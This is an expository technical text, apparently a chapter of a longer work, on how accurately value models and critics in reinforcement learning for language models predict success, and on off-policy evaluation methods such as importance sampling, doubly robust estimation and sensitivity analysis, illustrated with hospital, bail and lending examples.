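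Running the same test from several alternative next steps shows whether the value model ranks the available actions correctly.

### Predictions partway through a solution

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of this test on the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model for mathematics, working on competition problems. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate over 256 continuations. The critic's accuracy was low at first and reached about 65% late in training. A much simpler method, averaging the results of a few fresh continuations (nine by default), was between 70% and 90% accurate throughout.

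The 65% is less impressive than it looks. An average of nine results can't land within 0.05 of one half, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. If such averages still score 70% to 90%, most of the positions must have true values close to 0 or 1. The critic therefore missed about a third of the cases in a test where most positions led almost certainly to success or failure. It often gave high values to positions from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones.

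The critic was worse at ranking actions. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same position and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. Estimates from fresh continuations picked out the best step with high accuracy, which suggests that the steps usually did differ in their chance of success. Some of the comparisons must still have been close to ties, because many steps barely change that chance.

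The critic's errors were also larger later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps vary too much for that.

This critic scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. A critic can score this high while giving every possible next step in a given problem the same value. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognises the type of problem and ignores everything written afterwards has an explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81.

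### A critic no better than the average for the problem

Some real critics resemble that imaginary one. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare methods of predicting success from intermediate positions. For its mathematics part, they took about 1,000 problems and 5,000 unfinished solutions, and estimated each true value from 20 continuations. They froze the policy so that the critic did not have to track a changing one, and started both the policy and the critic from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model.

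The baseline prediction at every position in every solution was the average result of 40 complete attempts at the same problem, so it did not depend on how a particular attempt was going. The table gives the mean absolute error of each method, where lower is better. The ranges for mathematics come from two settings of the critic's training.

| Method | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
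| Average of 40 attempts at the problem | 0.164 | 0.215 |
| Critic, on data it had not trained on | 0.161–0.169 | 0.220 |
| Critic, on its own training data | 0.152–0.158 | 0.198 |
| Numca | 0.136 | 0.217 |

On new data, the critic predicted outcomes no better than the average outcome for the problem did, and most of its predictions were very close to that average. The average is a strong baseline because it comes from 40 attempts at the same problem, so matching it shows some skill at judging how hard a problem is. But a critic is meant to tell good positions from bad ones within an attempt, and it had no measurable advantage over the average in doing that.

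Numca, one of two replacements that Chen and colleagues propose, groups together attempts that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final results. It is a crude method, and it fails on science questions, where few intermediate numbers appear. Its lower error in mathematics shows that the unfinished solutions did contain usable information that the critic had missed. (None of these errors can be compared with zero. With only 20 continuations as the reference, even a perfect model would show an average error of about 0.09 at positions whose true value is one half.)

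### Why the predictions go flat

Li and colleagues call the flatness of such critics *value flattening*. They measured it on Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer small model. They sampled at least 128 continuations from each of 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 responses, stopping before 256 if the estimate was already precise enough.

Part of their explanation is that the squared loss on a response equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. To see why, write each error as

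v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

where v̄ is the mean of the predictions v_t, and R is the final result, the same target at every position. Squaring this and averaging over the positions gives the two squared terms and a cross term, which vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. For a response that succeeded (R = 1), predictions of 0.7 and 0.7 cost 0.09. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same mean and cost 0.13, even if 0.5 and 0.9 are exactly right.

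Squared loss does not always reward flat predictions. Suppose every attempt starts with a 50% chance of success, and the next step is equally likely to be good, raising the chance to 90%, or bad, lowering it to 10%. The table compares three critics over many attempts. Each makes one prediction before the step and one after it.

| Critic | Error of the mean | Variance within the response | Total loss |
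|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Predicts the true values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Predicts 0.9 or 0.1 after the step, at random | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The true values perform much better, because their gain in accuracy outweighs the variance they add. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would still reach the correct conditional average. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that although every position in a response gets the same label, the expected label at each position is still its true value.

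The third row concerns finite training. A critic that varies its predictions before it can tell good steps from bad ones does worse than one that doesn't vary them at all, and it has limited time to learn the difference because the policy keeps changing. This fits the results from Li and colleagues' toy maze, FrozenLake, where predictions became flatter as the maze grew while the training setup stayed the same.

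The remedy was to apply the loss at only three points per response, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. The error reductions of 11% to 36% were measured at those same three points, so they don't measure how much the new critic improved between them.

The remedy's test results also cast some doubt on the variance term as the main cause. When the researchers placed the three points at random, the resulting policy averaged 36.6% on mathematics tests, slightly below the 37.6% of ordinary PPO. With well-spaced fixed points, it reached 45.6%. Both versions have the same number of predictions in the variance term, so the spacing must matter a great deal. This favours the researchers' other explanation, that neighbouring positions repeatedly produce nearly the same update. However, a policy's test score is only indirect evidence about its critic.

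### Getting the direction right

A critic whose predictions barely change could still be useful if the small changes went in the right direction. Wang and colleagues compared the change in the critic's prediction between two points in a response with the change in the success rate of continuations. The directions agreed 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint they tested and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.99 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

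They then built a critic based on how the probability of success should change with each step. By Bayes' rule, if a step is four times as common in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail, it multiplies the odds of success by four, so a 50% chance becomes 80%. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions, so the new critic outputs an increment for each token, adds up the increments and converts the total into a probability.

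With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Leaving out changes too small to distinguish from noise raised the figures to 53.9% and 51.1%, still close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet the new critic raised the mathematics score of a policy based on the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, by 8.4 points over ordinary PPO. A developer therefore can't infer from a better policy that its critic has become accurate.

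### Forecasts for a whole task

Value models appear much more accurate at predicting whether an entire task will succeed. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts a policy's chance of success before the policy has written anything, using the opening prompt and a list of earlier prompts with the policy's result on each. This list lets the model assess a policy it has not seen before without further training, whereas an ordinary value model needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

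The researchers tested V0 on three language models while those models were being trained. They measured ranking accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. During the first pass through the data, V0 scored 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary value model, 0.54 to 0.66 for a reward model, and 0.65 to 0.69 for a lookup of similar earlier prompts. V0's lead over the ordinary value model shrank with time. Over all of training, V0 scored 0.904 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the ordinary value model scored 0.898, with equal calibration error.

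A value model like V0 can score well by learning only that strong policies succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues added a Bradley-Terry loss that compares two prompts for the *same* policy, which cancels anything the model adds to all of that policy's scores. Their AUC also compares results within one policy. V0 does predict which problems a given policy will solve, but it is designed to do so only before the policy starts writing.

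In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at every step, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The training reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability of success. The table gives AUC on recorded attempts in two text-based games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and a simulated online shop, WebShop.

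| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Agent after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained agent, with step number and length factored out | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In the third row, a formula that uses only the number of steps taken and the amount the agent has written beats the trained agent in two of the three environments, presumably because long attempts tend to fail. The fourth row shows that the agent did learn something beyond these two quantities, most of all in WebShop.

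Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld, with several attempts at each task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was much harder, though some early signal appeared in TextWorld. These forecasts would help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but would be much less help in deciding whether to interrupt an attempt that has gone wrong.

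### Comparing two actions from the same point

Some value models compare actions reasonably well, particularly when the actions lead to very different results. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested a PPO critic in ALFWorld, where the tasks are household chores such as cleaning a plate and putting it away. At randomly chosen points, they took each action the policy had proposed, used the critic to score the resulting situation, and played each branch to the end three times.

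For the 195 pairs of actions whose results differed, the critic gave the better action the higher value 57% of the time. It was right 53% of the time when the gap between the two values was in the lower half, and 71% of the time when the gap was in the top quarter. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other never did, and the critic got 11 of those right.

Three continuations give only a noisy estimate of an action's success rate, so the 57% probably understates the critic's accuracy. If two actions have true success rates of 60% and 40%, and three trials of each give different totals, the worse action has the higher total about a quarter of the time. A perfect critic would therefore score only about 75% on such pairs.

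The critic was also more useful than one would expect from the 57% figure. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it tried four candidate actions in copies of the game and took the one that led to the situation with the highest value, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four. Mistakes between nearly equal actions made little difference, and the critic was most reliable when the choice mattered.

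Gao and colleagues also compared two ways to value an action that has not been taken. Q-PPO learns action values directly from the returns of executed actions. The other variant predicts the next observation with a world model and applies the critic to the predicted situation. They tested both in ScienceWorld, a harder game of elementary science tasks. They replayed an attempt up to a random step, took a different action and played on to the end, which gave two real outcomes from the same starting point. Among pairs with different outcomes and value gaps in roughly the top fifth, Q-PPO gave the higher value to the successful action 76% of the time, and the world-model variant did so 85% of the time. Late in training, the full version of the method was close to chance on pairs with smaller gaps.

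A large gap often meant that one action had ruined the task. In one case the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on air didn't end the game, but it made the task impossible because air can't be moved into a box. The critics from three training runs valued focusing on air at 0.03 to 0.34 and going to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. In real continuations, the agent succeeded 0 times out of 24 after focusing on air and 19 times after going to the hallway.

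Large gaps can become less reliable, however. When the researchers stopped updating the world model while the policy kept learning, large-gap comparisons late in training were right only 53% to 64% of the time, against 88% to 93% with updates. A developer who relied on a single earlier measurement of how accuracy varies with gap size would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of these comparisons.

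Local ranking can also be poor outside language tasks. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated trading game with a known best policy. The paper compares a critic's preference between two nearby trades with complete simulated returns in 120 cases. It names inaccurate local ranking as a plausible cause of PPO's weak results in one version of the game.

The most accurate comparisons come from a model trained only to make them. Running two machine-learning programs to see which scores higher can take hours, so in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, ForeCritic, to predict the winner. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. They call this kind of model a World Reward Model. It predicts the winner directly, without describing how the programs would run.

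On 12,438 new pairs of programs, ForeCritic chose the better one 79.4% of the time. The same model scored 54.5% before this training, and general-purpose language models used as judges scored 53% to 62%. ForeCritic was right on 95.2% of the 38% of pairs where it was most confident, and on about 70% of the rest. When neither program had appeared in training, its accuracy was 71.5%. All 26 tasks did appear in training, so the experiment didn't test how well it would do on a new task. The data also excluded near-ties, which would have been the hardest pairs.

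Lee and colleagues also prove that a selector that first predicts how a program will run can't beat the best possible direct selector with the same inputs, because a prediction computed from those inputs adds no evidence. The world-model version's win over Q-PPO is consistent with this theorem, which concerns the best possible selector and implies little about networks with limited training. A world model learns from every observation, including those in failed attempts, while Q-PPO has only final results from which to learn how actions differ.

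The accuracy a value model needs depends on what its predictions replace. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a selector that was right on 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three programming agents. Two of those agents normally run every candidate program, so the selector's predictions replaced real results. The third already relied on a language model's judgments to avoid most runs. The ALFWorld critic, with 57% accuracy, helped a great deal because it replaced a vote among the policy's own guesses.

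### What a good score leaves open

Most of the high scores above come from distinguishing promising cases from hopeless ones, so they are weak evidence that a model can predict what an untried action would have done in a particular case.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 90% chance of recovery without surgery and the other half have a 10% chance. Surgery adds five percentage points for everyone, and half of each group receives it at random. A model that knows all four probabilities exactly has an AUC of 0.91, while a model that ignores surgery has an AUC of 0.90. If the cases were a language model's tasks, a researcher could restart the same case and try both options, which would show what the second model misses. The hospital can't rerun a patient, so its records show each patient's outcome either with surgery or without it.

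## When do records show what an untried action would have done?

For a patient who didn't have surgery, a hospital's records may include similar patients who did. Whether their outcomes show what surgery would have done for that patient depends mostly on how the doctors decided whom to operate on.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, π_b, and the one being evaluated is the *target policy*, π. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the usual motive, which is that a doctor wants to assess a new treatment but a randomised trial would be slow, expensive or unethical.

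Suppose a hospital has records of 100 severe and 100 mild patients, and its doctors mostly treated the severe ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 82 (82%) |

Treated patients did better in both groups, but they did worse overall because most of them were severe cases. A value model trained only on treatment and survival would learn the bottom row and predict that treatment lowers survival by 15 points.

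We estimate the value of treating everyone by averaging the survival rates of treated patients in the severe and mild groups. Each group is half the population, so the estimate is (60% + 95%)/2 = 77.5%. The same calculation with untreated patients gives (50% + 90%)/2 = 70% for treating no one.

### The three conditions

Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under action a, whether or not the patient received it. The records contain Y(a) only for the action each patient received, so the adjusted figures depend on three conditions.

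*The actions must be well defined.* If the record shows action a, the recorded outcome must be Y(a). This fails if "treated" covers two different doses, or if treating one patient affects another's outcome, as vaccination can.

Under *no unrecorded confounding*, the choice of action is independent of the outcomes Y(a) among patients with the same recorded description x. In a hospital, Taufiq explains, this means the data include all the outcome-relevant information clinicians use to choose treatments.

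*Coverage* means that in any situation x where the target policy might take an action a, the behaviour policy took that action with positive probability: π_b(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

Together these turn a quantity that nobody can observe into one that anyone with the records can calculate:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_x P(x) E[Y(a) | x]

= Σ_x P(x) E[Y(a) | x, A = a]

= Σ_x P(x) E[Y | x, A = a]

The second line follows from the absence of unrecorded confounding, and the third from well-defined actions. Coverage ensures that the records contain cases for estimating each average in the last line. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, there must be no unrecorded confounding at each decision, given everything recorded up to that point. Statisticians call this *sequential ignorability*.

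The records can't establish that the second condition holds. The table could be exactly the same whether the doctors chose among severe patients by tossing a coin, which satisfies the condition, or held treatment back from those who looked frail, which violates it. A randomised trial satisfies the condition by design. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, say that some fully automated systems do too, such as online recommenders designed to use only recorded variables. But automation alone isn't enough, because automated policies at technology companies also depend on features that nobody logs, as Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

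### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to the records that the target policy would have produced more often. Each record's weight is

ρ = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

and the estimate is the average of ρY over all records. Ek and colleagues trace this idea to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

If the policy is to treat everyone, each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, each treated mild patient gets 1/0.2 = 5, and untreated patients get 0. The 48 severe survivors then count as 60 and the 19 mild survivors as 95, so the estimated survival rate is 155/200, or 77.5%.

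The method's weakness is its large weights. One more death among the treated mild patients would have lowered the estimate by 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for one more death among the treated severe patients.

For a sequence of H decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, ρ_{1:H} = ρ_1 ρ_2 … ρ_H. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compare several versions, of which the first two are:

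- whole-record: ρ_{1:H} Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t
- step-wise: Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ_{1:t} r_t

The step-wise version has lower variance because it weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, leaving out later ones, which can't have affected it. A third version divides by the average weight in the data. This usually reduces the variance further but introduces some bias, which disappears as the records accumulate.

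### Predicting the missing outcomes

The alternative is to train a value model on the records and use it to estimate the target policy's value. When there is only one decision, this means fitting Q̂(x, a) to the outcomes and averaging its predictions for the actions the target policy would choose.

For sequences, a standard method is *fitted Q-evaluation*, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced. It works as follows:

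1. Start with Q̂_0 = 0 everywhere.
2. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), calculate the target y = r + γ Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) Q̂_{k−1}(s′, a′).
3. Fit a new model Q̂_k(s, a) to these targets by ordinary regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates account for all H decisions.
5. Average Σ_a π(a | s_1) Q̂_H(s_1, a) over the recorded starting situations.

This is bootstrapping as in the commuting example, except that the sum in step 2 runs over the actions the *target* policy would take next, regardless of what the recorded person did. This lets the method estimate the value of a policy nobody followed, but it also introduces errors, because some of those actions may be rare or missing in the records.

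The model's estimates don't involve multiplying weights together, so they vary much less from one set of records to another. But if the model can't represent the true values, its estimates can be biased. Jiang and Li consider this a serious defect because the bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

### Combining the two

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the value model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For one decision, the estimate is the average of

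Σ_a π(a | x) Q̂(x, a) + ρ [Y − Q̂(x, A)]

where A is the recorded action. The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the second is its error on the recorded action, with an importance weight.

The bad model from the start of the section ignores severity and predicts 67% survival for every treated patient. It predicts 53.6 survivors among the 80 treated severe patients, but 48 survived. That difference of −5.6 becomes −7 when multiplied by 1.25. It predicts 13.4 survivors among the 20 treated mild patients, but 19 survived. That difference of +5.6 becomes +28 when multiplied by 5. The net correction is 21 survivors in 200 patients, or 10.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 67% to exactly 77.5%.

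The estimate is also correct when the value model is right but the weights are wrong. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that doctors chose each patient's treatment by coin toss, and so gives every treated patient a weight of 2. Importance sampling then produces 67%. But if the value model is right about each group, its errors within each group add up to zero, and they still add up to zero after being multiplied by the wrong weight, so the doubly robust estimate stays at 77.5%. With both the bad model and the bad weights, the estimate is 67%, so "doubly robust" means only that the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are right.

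The version for sequences applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end:

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimate on Mountain Car, a simulated driving task with 100 steps, using 5,000 episodes of random actions. When the data were suitably divided between fitting the value model and correcting it, the estimate had a smaller error than either step-wise or weighted importance sampling for all four target policies. The division matters because a model tested on the same records it was fitted to appears to need less correction than it does. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimate for two of the four policies. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the method with weighted ratios and a way to blend it with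 purely model-based predictions.

### When severity is missing

All of these calculations used severity. If the hospital never recorded it, the only available figures are 67% and 82%, and no choice of estimator helps. Weighting requires the probability of treatment at each level of severity, and the model requires the survival rates at each level. Namkoong and colleagues note that neither method can correct for an unrecorded confounder. More data won't help either, because records of a million patients whose treatments were chosen in the same way would only give the same 67% and 82% more precisely.

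Now suppose the hospital did record severity, but its doctors treated every severe patient. The records show that 90% of untreated mild patients survive, but contain no untreated severe patients. The survival rate for untreated severe patients could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the value of treating no one could be anything from (0% + 90%)/2 = 45% to (100% + 90%)/2 = 95%. A value model would still output a single number, as it would for the back road that the driver never took.

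But coverage depends on the target policy. The same records determine the value of treating only the severe patients, (60% + 90%)/2 = 75%, because doctors tried both actions this policy requires.

Real coverage is usually a matter of degree. Theorists summarise it in a coefficient that grows as the records become thinner in the situations the target policy would reach. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results in which this coefficient multiplies the amount of data needed. If it is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an improved policy without further assumptions. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval and holding off deployment. (Some training methods instead lower their estimates for poorly covered actions.)

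### Long plans

Records that cover a single decision well can still contain almost no examples of a long plan. Suppose a behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and we want to evaluate a fixed 20-step plan. Each step of a record matches the plan with probability 1/2, so the whole record matches with probability 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

Importance sampling gives a record that matches the plan a weight of 1,048,576 and every other record a weight of 0. Even with a million records, there is a 39% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then 0 however good the plan is. Namkoong and colleagues found that coverage became a problem beyond about ten steps in their medical simulations.

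A good value model reduces this noise but can't always remove it. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator in the hardest setting, where nothing is known about how one history resembles another. The limit contains the squares of the multiplied ratios. Doubly robust estimation with a perfect value model reaches this limit, so no unbiased method can do better without further assumptions.

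The Markov property is the further assumption that usually helps. When it holds, no single record has to follow the whole plan. One record can provide evidence about step 3 and another about step 4, and fitted Q-evaluation combines them.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind. It assumes that action values are linear in d known features, that the analyst knows the behaviour policy, and that a coverage coefficient C is finite. The number of records that suffices for an error of at most ε then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

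C⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε²

This is a lot of data, but doubling the length of the plan multiplies the number by only 128 if C stays the same. With exact matching, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies it by about a million.

### Good coverage of hidden states is not enough

In many real problems the records leave out part of the situation, such as the true stage of a disease. Jajoo's *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (September 2026) proves that such records can fail to show what an untried action would have done, even when they cover the hidden states and include observations that help to identify them.

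The proof uses a robot that moves down a corridor with two lanes that look identical in the records. At each step the robot can hold its lane, take a gate to lane 0, or take a gate to lane 1. At the first step, though, holding puts the robot in lane θ, and the analyst doesn't know whether θ is 0 or 1. At the end, the robot receives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if it is in lane 1 and 1/4 if it is in lane 0.

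The target policy always holds, so its value is 3/4 or 1/4 depending on θ. The behaviour policy picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 on the first step. On each later step, it chooses the gate it used last with probability 2/3, or holds with probability 2/3 if it has never used a gate. It takes each of the other two actions with probability 1/6.

Once the robot passes through a gate, its lane no longer depends on θ, so the rest of the episode carries no information about θ. Only a fraction (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of episodes with H steps avoid every gate, or about one in 22,000 when H = 24. The best possible method needs 43 episodes to identify the right value with 90% reliability when H = 4, 1,110 when H = 12, and 143,982 when H = 24.

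The result is striking because the setup meets conditions that sound reassuring:

- The behaviour policy depends only on its own recorded actions, and the analyst knows it exactly, so there is no unrecorded confounding.
- It takes every action with probability at least 1/6 at every step.
- After the first step, the robot is in each lane at least a third of the time.
- What happens next in the records helps to distinguish the current lane, averaging over the histories that lead to that lane.

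None of the constants that measure these conditions gets worse as H grows. An analyst still needs a number of episodes proportional to (3/2)^H log(1/δ) to estimate the value within 1/8 with failure probability δ (for δ up to 1/4), even with complete knowledge of both candidate environments and unlimited computing power. Jajoo used ChatGPT in developing the arguments and provides a version of the main proofs verified in Lean, a proof-checking program.

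The fourth condition is the misleading one. The behaviour policy tends to repeat its last gate, so its next action is a good clue to the robot's current lane. But the target's value depends on where the *first hold* led, and passing through a gate erases that information. If the behaviour policy had not depended on its past actions, long corridors would have failed the fourth condition, and the analyst would have had a warning. Counting the policy's memory as part of the situation also restores the warning, because "has never used a gate" then becomes a separate situation, which gets exponentially rare.

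The theorem concerns a specially built environment and a fixed set of records, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that typical problems are this hard. In the same corridor, seven new episodes under the target policy would be enough for 90% reliability, whatever the length. Four episodes under the old policy would also be enough if the records showed the lane once, at the second step.

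*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) gives a second construction, in which the observations help identify the hidden state without the recorded actions. The useful fraction of records is 1/4^(H−1), where H is the number of steps in the plan, so for an 11-step plan it is one in 1,048,576.

Extra measurements of the hidden state, taken before a reset erases it, solve the problem if the sensor's error rates are known. If the sensor has an unknown bias and these early readings are the only ones, the number of records needed still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, because the analyst can't separate the bias from the quantity of interest. Readings taken after a reset contain nothing about the old state, but the analyst can use them to calibrate the sensor because it is known how often each new state should occur. With a fixed number of readings of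 both kinds, the number of records needed no longer grows with the length of the plan.

### Outcomes that exist only for approved cases

Bail decisions leave a simpler gap in the records. The court later learns whether a released defendant committed another crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective labels problem* in a 2017 paper. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms.

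Two of the three conditions are in doubt here. A judge may notice something in court that never enters the file (confounding), and some kinds of defendant may never be released (lack of coverage). If nothing unrecorded affects both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of defendant has a real chance of release, the released cases determine the answer. For cases where judges see more than the file contains, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers.

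Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, made progress by using differences between judges. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), both studies relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Random assignment makes their caseloads comparable. An analyst can have the algorithm remove the 20 defendants it rates most dangerous from the lenient judge's 90, then compare reoffending among the remaining 70 with reoffending among the strict judge's 70. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so it works even if the judges saw things the algorithm didn't. But there are no such outcomes for the 10 defendants the lenient judge detained, so the method can't evaluate an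 algorithm that would release them.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when experts see only the recorded information. If every expert rejects a certain kind of case, there are no approved cases of that kind to reweight. They propose treating consistent rejection as evidence of a bad outcome and filling in that outcome for those cases. This makes sense if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it as if it were fact.

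### Ranges in place of a single number

An analyst often suspects some hidden confounding but doubts that it is extreme. The analyst can then use *sensitivity analysis*, which means assuming a limit on the confounding and computing every value the policy could have given that limit and the records.

Ek and colleagues set the limit with a number Γ (gamma). Let p̂ be the probability of treatment estimated from the recorded variables, and p the true probability once the hidden variable is included. Their assumption is that the odds p/(1 − p) differ from p̂/(1 − p̂) by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. A value of 1 means that there is no hidden confounding. Since 1/p = 1 + (1 − p)/p, the correct weight w for a treated patient under the policy of treating everyone must satisfy

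1 + (1/Γ)(1/p̂ − 1) ≤ w ≤ 1 + Γ(1/p̂ − 1)

At the hospital that didn't record severity, doctors treated half of the patients, so p̂ = 0.5. They treated 80% of severe patients (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4), so the true Γ is 4. The allowed weights run from 1.25 to 5. These endpoints are the two weights we used when severity was known, but the analyst doesn't know which patient gets which.

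To find the highest possible value of treating everyone, we give the 33 treated patients who died the smallest weight, 1.25, which makes them stand for 41.25 patients. The weights must add up to 200, so the survivors stand for the other 158.75, or 79.4%. The other limits come from similar calculations.

| Assumed limit Γ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 67% | 82% |
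| 1.5 | 58.8% to 72.5% | 77.5% to 85% |
| 4 (the truth) | 41.9% to 79.4% | 55% to 88.8% |
| No limit | 33.5% to 83.5% | 41% to 91% |

At Γ = 1.5 the ranges don't overlap, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that treatment is harmful. The assumed limit is too low, so neither range contains its true value (77.5% and 70%). The ranges begin to overlap at about Γ = 1.83. At the true limit of 4, both contain their true values but are too wide to show which policy is better, so the analyst can't tell from these records, which lack severity, whether the treatment works.

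Analysts can't determine the right value of Γ from the records either. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who made the decisions, and Ek and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, since a higher Γ makes the assumption more credible but the answer less informative. Analysts can also use a recorded variable as a rough guide. If leaving out age would change the odds of treatment by a factor of 2, an analyst who believes that nothing unrecorded matters more than age might set Γ to 2.

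Hidden confounding can bias estimates much more when records cover a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which half of the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and treatment has no effect. Suppose that at each of ten decisions, doctors treat patients with the trait 55% of the time and other patients 45% of the time. Among patients treated all ten times, about 88% have the trait. Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate that always treating gives a good outcome about 88% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

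Useful ranges for sequences of decisions require further restrictions. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information affects only one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives with suspected sepsis. They define Γ by comparing two patients with the same recorded history, which would give the hospital above a Γ of 16. In a sepsis simulator with Γ set to 5, their method showed that giving antibiotics first was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method that only scales the importance weights could no longer show this at 1.75, so it would have failed at the simulator's true Γ of 5.

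Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden variables to affect every decision in a process with no fixed end, but assume that earlier actions don't influence those variables. This may hold for a patient's income, but not for the unrecorded side effects of an earlier drug. Without such a restriction, they warn, the bounds on a policy's value may need to be "exponentially conservative".

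Even the last row of the table can show that a value model is wrong. If a model predicted that 90% of these 200 patients would survive if the hospital treated everyone, it would be wrong whatever the doctors had seen, because the records rule out anything above 83.5%. Taufiq applies the same reasoning to digital twins, which are simulators meant to reproduce a real system such as a patient's body. He derives bounds for sequences of decisions, and these bounds hold under any amount of confounding. Apart from sampling error, a twin is wrong if its predictions fall outside the bounds, but it may still be wrong if they fall inside.

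## What happened when treatment models were judged from patient records?

Researchers usually test a learned treatment policy on old hospital records, because trying an unproven one on patients would be unethical. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained such policies on health records. Of these, 45 tested their policies only on old records, two used simulated patients, and three included a prospective trial in people.

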